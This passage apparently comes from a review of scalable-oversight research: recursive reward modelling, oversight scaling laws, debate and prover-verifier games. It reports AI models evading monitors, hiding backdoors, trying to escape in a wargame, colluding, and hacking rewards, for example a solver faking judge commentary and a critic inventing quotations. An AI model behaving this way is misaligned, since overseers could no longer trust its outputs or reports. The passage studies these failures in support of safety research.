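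Shao and colleagues add that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. To judge a grader's reliability, it is more important to know what fraction of the proofs that pass all 64 checks are wrong. The competitions supplied only 24 problems, too few to show that this fraction is low.

Proofs share some features with fuzzy tasks. No program can check a proof in ordinary language, and deciding whether an argument has omitted too much detail takes judgement. But experts largely agree on what a valid proof is, and when someone names a specific fault, another expert can usually confirm it by reading a few lines. Meta-verification depends on faults being this easy to confirm, and in fuzzy tasks they may not be. If a grader objects that a research plan overestimates how well its results will carry over to larger models, a checker asked whether that fault exists has to answer almost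 the same hard question as the grader. The labels from DeepSeek's experts were also trustworthy from the start, which developers can't assume for fuzzy tasks. DeepSeek's system shows that a model can help to label its successor's training data without obvious harm over two rounds, on work that experts could still grade.

### How errors compound

Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes accumulate. They hoped that if developers could limit the errors, an argument like mathematical induction would apply, in which the first model is aligned and each aligned model produces an aligned successor. But induction requires every step to hold. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all of the first ten steps succeed only about 60% of the time.

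Errors could also shrink as they pass from one model to the next. Suppose each model makes new mistakes on 2% of cases and also inherits half of its predecessor's error rate. The error rate then settles at 4%. If each model inherits 90%, the rate settles at 20%, and if it inherits everything, the errors grow with each round. Leike and colleagues suggest lowering the inherited share with ensembles and with models trained to look for mistakes. We can't tell from DeepSeek's results what that share was.

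Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate the chance of success when the models being overseen try to evade oversight. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and an evader, with separate Elo ratings for the two roles:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Each model also has an Elo rating for its general ability. In the simplest case, a model's rating in each role rises linearly with its general rating. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and the whole sequence fails if any step fails.

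Suppose a target model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and both slopes are 1, so each extra point of general ability adds one point in each role. Suppose also that the domain gap, the target's rating as an evader minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer, is 0. This game favours overseers, because if two models had equal general ability, the overseer would be rated 400 points above the evader and would win 91% of the time. Developers can bridge the 400-point difference in general ability in one step or divide it equally among several.

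| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success at all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer, but it must win more of them. Since no step can have more than a 91% chance of success, a long series of tiny steps almost certainly fails somewhere. If the game favours neither side at equal ability and the domain gap is 400, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case. With equal slopes, recursion helps only if overseeing is inherently easier than evading, which is a version of the assumption that evaluation is easier than production.

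To find realistic slopes, the researchers had language models play four games. In Mafia, villagers had to identify a hidden killer. In a coding game, one model hid a backdoor in a program and another inspected it. In a wargame, a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. In debate, two models argued before a judge, who acted as the overseer. For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the coding game, 9.4% for the wargame and 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

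The slopes differed a lot between games. In debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In the coding game, the evader's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the overseer's hardly rose. This was mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those written by weaker models.

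These percentages depend on strong assumptions. The researchers measured single steps and multiplied the results, as if success at one step had no effect on the next, and they assumed the fitted lines would continue without levelling off. They measured general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, so the measure partly reflects what people like. The models evaded oversight because a prompt instructed them to, and the overseer had one chance per step and could not investigate and try again. The figures are better for comparing types of game than for estimating the risk of a real training programme, though even the most favourable hypothetical case above reached only 58%.

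### Errors where reviewers are weakest

A sequence can also fail when no model is trying to evade anything. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do alignment research and help to assess whether the next generation is safe. They assume that the agents aren't *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Training on human approval still leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't know to look for them. One example is a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

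In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. But deployment may be the decisive test of whether an advanced model is safe, and the model could already have done damage by the time anyone discovers the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current protocols such as recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification and debate solve this problem. The protocols divide a hard evaluation into parts and assume that a person can judge each part correctly. But some parts will themselves be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to a much larger one. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the evaluation still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

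People can judge every part correctly and still combine the judgements wrongly. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each accurately report a reassuring result that is three times as likely for a model that isn't scheming. If the results are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rely on the same false assumption, and that if they do, a scheming model would produce reassuring results as often as one that isn't scheming. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%.

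In a deductive argument, the conclusion follows if each step is sound, so people can check the steps separately. In recursive reward modelling, the person who gives the final score has to decide how to combine the assistants' reports. For the novel, roughly weighing plot against prose would probably be enough. For a safety assessment, the person would need to know which reports share a weakness, and the assistants that wrote them may have the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues find no existing protocol that handles this satisfactorily.

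Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often such errors occur, but they propose ways to find out. For example, one team could hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest reducing the amount of evidence to combine. One agent would produce a few new pieces of research meant to capture what a large collection has established, and a second agent would test them by trying to predict the collection's conclusions from the new pieces alone. People could then check the smaller set more carefully.

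### Are developers using it?

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield claim in passing in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Their main concern is that the volume of AI-written code and experiments will overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent examiner without AI help, and must stop developing it if they can't explain it. Recursive reward modelling would make such audits more useful because it deliberately has humans do less of the evaluation.

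The DeepSeek system is a partial counterexample to their claim. Its developers documented a grader trained on expert scores, a second model that checked the grader's reasons, and two rounds of training on labels no person had supplied. But the system is a specialised research model for mathematics, and experts could still grade its best proofs. Bodkin and colleagues quote a definition of scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. DeepSeek's prover beat the best human score on the Putnam competition, so it arguably meets the definition for writing proofs, though not for judging them. If the claim is about supervising general-purpose models on work that people can't evaluate, the DeepSeek case doesn't refute it. The claim covers only published work, however, and laboratories may use methods they haven't described.

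## Debate and other contests between models

In recursive reward modelling, a person relies on assistants' reports that no other model has an incentive to contradict. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The models are rewarded for winning, so each has an incentive to contradict the other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a training method.

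Debate might work because lying convincingly could be harder than refuting a lie. A false argument has to withstand scrutiny at every point, while an opponent needs to expose only one flaw that the judge can confirm. If lying is harder, honest arguments win more often, and training on wins makes them more common.

### A debate over a text the judge can't read

Many experiments give the debaters information that the judge lacks. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual set-up, with questions from a reading test called QuALITY. Both debaters read a long passage and argue for opposing answers, but the judge sees only the debate.

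Suppose the passage is a 5,000-word story, and the question is why Mara sold her farm. The correct answer is that she had to pay her brother's debts. The first debater argues for this answer and quotes a letter in which the brother begs for money. The second has to argue that the well ran dry, and quotes a line about mud at the bottom of the well in August. Both quotations are genuine, so the judge can't yet choose. The first debater then quotes a later passage in which Mara draws clear water on the morning she signs the sale. The second can reply that she decided in August, but has no quotation to support this. The judge picks the correct answer after reading a few hundred words of debate and almost none of the story.

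The false case lost because of a single sentence, which the judge could weigh without knowing the rest. It might have won if the other debater had missed that sentence, or if the judge had found the mud more vivid. Training debaters to win rewards them for finding decisive evidence, but it rewards vivid writing just as much if that sways the judge.

### The complexity result and optimal play

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks one model's answer can settle questions whose answers come with a short proof. If two models debate optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

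An opponent makes the judge's job easier in a debate, as it does in a board game. Proving that White can force a win by listing every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe, but if two perfect players play one game, the judge only has to see who wins. In a debate, each statement is a move, and the transcript is one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments.

Optimal play is a demanding assumption, because finding the best move may take far more computation than any real model has. The result also requires a judge who correctly decides the small question at the end. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras relaxed the assumption of optimal play with *doubly-efficient debate*, in which an honest debater with realistic computing power can succeed against a dishonest one with exponentially more.

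### When debate supplies missing information

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, tested debates about passages the judges could not see. When the judges had to guess between two answers without help, the language models among them were right 48% of the time and the people 60%. After reading a debate between stronger models, the language models were right 76% of the time and the people 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive increased the judges' accuracy further.

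Some of this gain comes from the debaters finding evidence for the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which also tested mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the judge lacked the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had all the information and lacked only skill.

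Debate did beat *consultancy* on all the tasks in that study. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. This can be an easy baseline to beat. In one experiment described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that believes the consultant equally often whether it is right or wrong will be correct only half the time.

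Arnesen, Rein and Michael used a better-calibrated judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained a Llama model to debate itself about passages the judge could not see. As the model got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants, which argue without an opponent, to be more convincing produced no such improvement.

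### When the judge can see everything

A developer who wants to reward difficult work usually has a judge that can read the work but can't assess it well. Elasky and colleagues tested this case with programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, decided whether the solution was right and argued for that conclusion, so neither side had to defend a position it had judged false. A weaker model then gave the verdict.

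The table shows how much better the judge did than when it heard only from the solver. The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
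| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |

The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the three successful pairings, but had no measurable advantage in the other two. The judges in those two pairings also did less checking of their own when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, when it mostly summarised the critic's claims.

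Where debate helped, it lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In this form, debate works much like the AI critics that help human graders. Five pairings are too few to establish the condition as a rule, particularly since the three where debate helped also involved the most capable models.

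In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
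| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but the comparison with a single adviser is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower and finished only 9 points higher. The percentages imply fewer than 100 people in each group, so the final difference could be due to chance. Gemma's fall was significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's was not quite. A weak AI judge can evidently do worse with a debate than without one.

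### Training a model through debate

None of the results for judges with full information involved training, where a debater has thousands of chances to discover what sways the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics as follows:

1. The policy writes a solution.
2. The same policy, given a different prompt, acts as a critic and argues against the solution within a word limit.
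3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker judge that never changes, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. If six of eight verdicts favour the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
5. Both roles' rewards update the one policy.

The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison where the policy trained directly on them. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when the judge scored solutions without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the policy trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between judging without a critic and training on the correct answers.

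Accuracy after the peak matters more than those two points. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The solver learned to add fake commentary from the judge, which appeared in about 90% of solutions before training was a third complete. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. On tasks without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak accuracy is valuable even if that peak is only slightly higher.

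The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. It became easier to exploit, but letting the solver rebut the critic made up for much of the loss. The usual judge gained nothing from the rebuttal. Rebuttals may therefore help weak judges more during training than Elasky's tests of fixed models suggest.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. It found real gaps in solutions, but it also quibbled over wording, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. A limit of 50 to 150 words kept the contest balanced, but it may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's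 accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

A further experiment suggests that persuasion is a bottleneck. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training, developers would keep only the solver's first response. They can therefore tolerate a critic that exaggerates or even lies, as long as the solver learns to write correct solutions. This is reasonable for mathematics, where the researchers could check that the solver had learned to do so. On fuzzy tasks, exaggerated or false objections might push the solver towards work that is merely hard to attack, such as a research plan that commits to very little. Kenton and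 colleagues did not test such tasks.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debate can also fail when the judge is careful and the critic honest. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, has no factor between 1 and its square root. It divides this into a million claims, each about a small part of the range, and all but one are true. A quick test shows the opponent that the number isn't prime, and therefore that one of the claims is false. To say which one, the opponent would have to find the factor, which nobody can do in practice for a well-chosen number of this size. The dishonest debater can't locate the false claim either. If the opponent can challenge only one claim, it has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the false one.

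This is an *obfuscated argument*, one so long that neither side can locate its flaw. In the example, a judge could accept the quick test as a refutation. An argument that a new AI system is safe may have no such test, in which case the opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A judge who rejects long arguments for that reason will also reject sound ones. A perfect debater could solve the problem by finding the factor, but real models have limited computing power.

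Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a protocol to deal with this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The two models have different jobs:

1. The *prover* divides its claim into smaller ones.
2. The *estimator* gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for the judge to check.

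The estimator no longer has to find the flaw in an argument to avoid losing, so the prover can't benefit from a flaw that neither model can locate. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can assign each step a 99% probability of being true. To win, the prover would have to name a step for which 99% is clearly wrong, and it doesn't know of one.

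The proof shows that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. It holds only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts change the probability of the whole only slightly. A chain of 100 necessary steps is not stable. If every step is true but the estimator assigns each a probability of 99%, the prover can point to an error of only one percentage point on any step. But if the steps are independent, those estimates imply that the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰). An argument with several lines of support, each sufficient on its own, is much less sensitive to such errors.

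The guarantee therefore doesn't cover true claims that people can support only with long, fragile arguments. It also depends on the judge being right about the simplest claims, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* doubts that this holds for fuzzy research tasks. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the two roles on long texts with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

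### Training a strong model to convince a small one

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model, the *prover*, writes a solution, and a small grader, the *verifier*, estimates whether it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used such a game in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* to make solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check. They had found that training a model only to reach correct answers could make its reasoning harder for people to follow.

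The prover is told to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that it accepts. The researchers then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution, using the known answers, and start another round. The verifier learns to resist the tricks of earlier sneaky provers, so a helpful prover has to write solutions that convince a stricter verifier.

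Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People who took no part in the training and checked solutions under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's work. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, so the game doesn't protect people from a model that is trying to mislead them.

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. A developer might accept that where people have to approve each solution. The method also needs an answer key, both to train the verifier and to decide whether the prover has fulfilled its role. Expert labels are one way to start without an answer key, as DeepSeek did with its proof grader.

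### Opponents that compete and a judge they can't exploit

A debate gives a reliable signal only if both sides try to win. The reward encourages this, because a critic that lets a bad solution pass loses the reward that the solver gains. But the two debaters are often copies of one model. If that model already has goals of its own, it may give up some reward to have a false answer accepted, much like a grader that misreports on purpose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that such models could easily collude. They plan to start debate training before the models are misaligned enough to collude, and to discourage collusion from then on.

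Copies of a model can also fail to compete even without colluding, because a critic with the same parameters as the solver probably makes the same mistakes and so won't flag them. Using separate models would reduce this problem, but Kenton and colleagues found that ready-made critics that weren't trained alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic.

Training can tolerate a judge's mistakes as long as true answers still earn more reward than false ones. If an aggressive critic persuades a judge to reject 60% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones, training still favours correct solutions, but if the judge rejects 90% of both, the policy learns nothing about correctness. As with any grader, the greater danger is a consistent error, such as a preference for answers that match a common prejudice.

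A group of judges might reduce the effect of such prejudices. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, 65.3% of group decisions were correct, compared with 57.6% for individuals. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing, and with AI judges it could do harm. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to which the researchers had assigned true or false beliefs, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured correct answers.

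Even rare mistakes by the judge may matter more in training than in a single debate. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues analyse debate as a learning problem instead of a game with a known judge in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). They prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the model learns. They also find cases in which a model could learn more from the same judge by a method other than adversarial debate.
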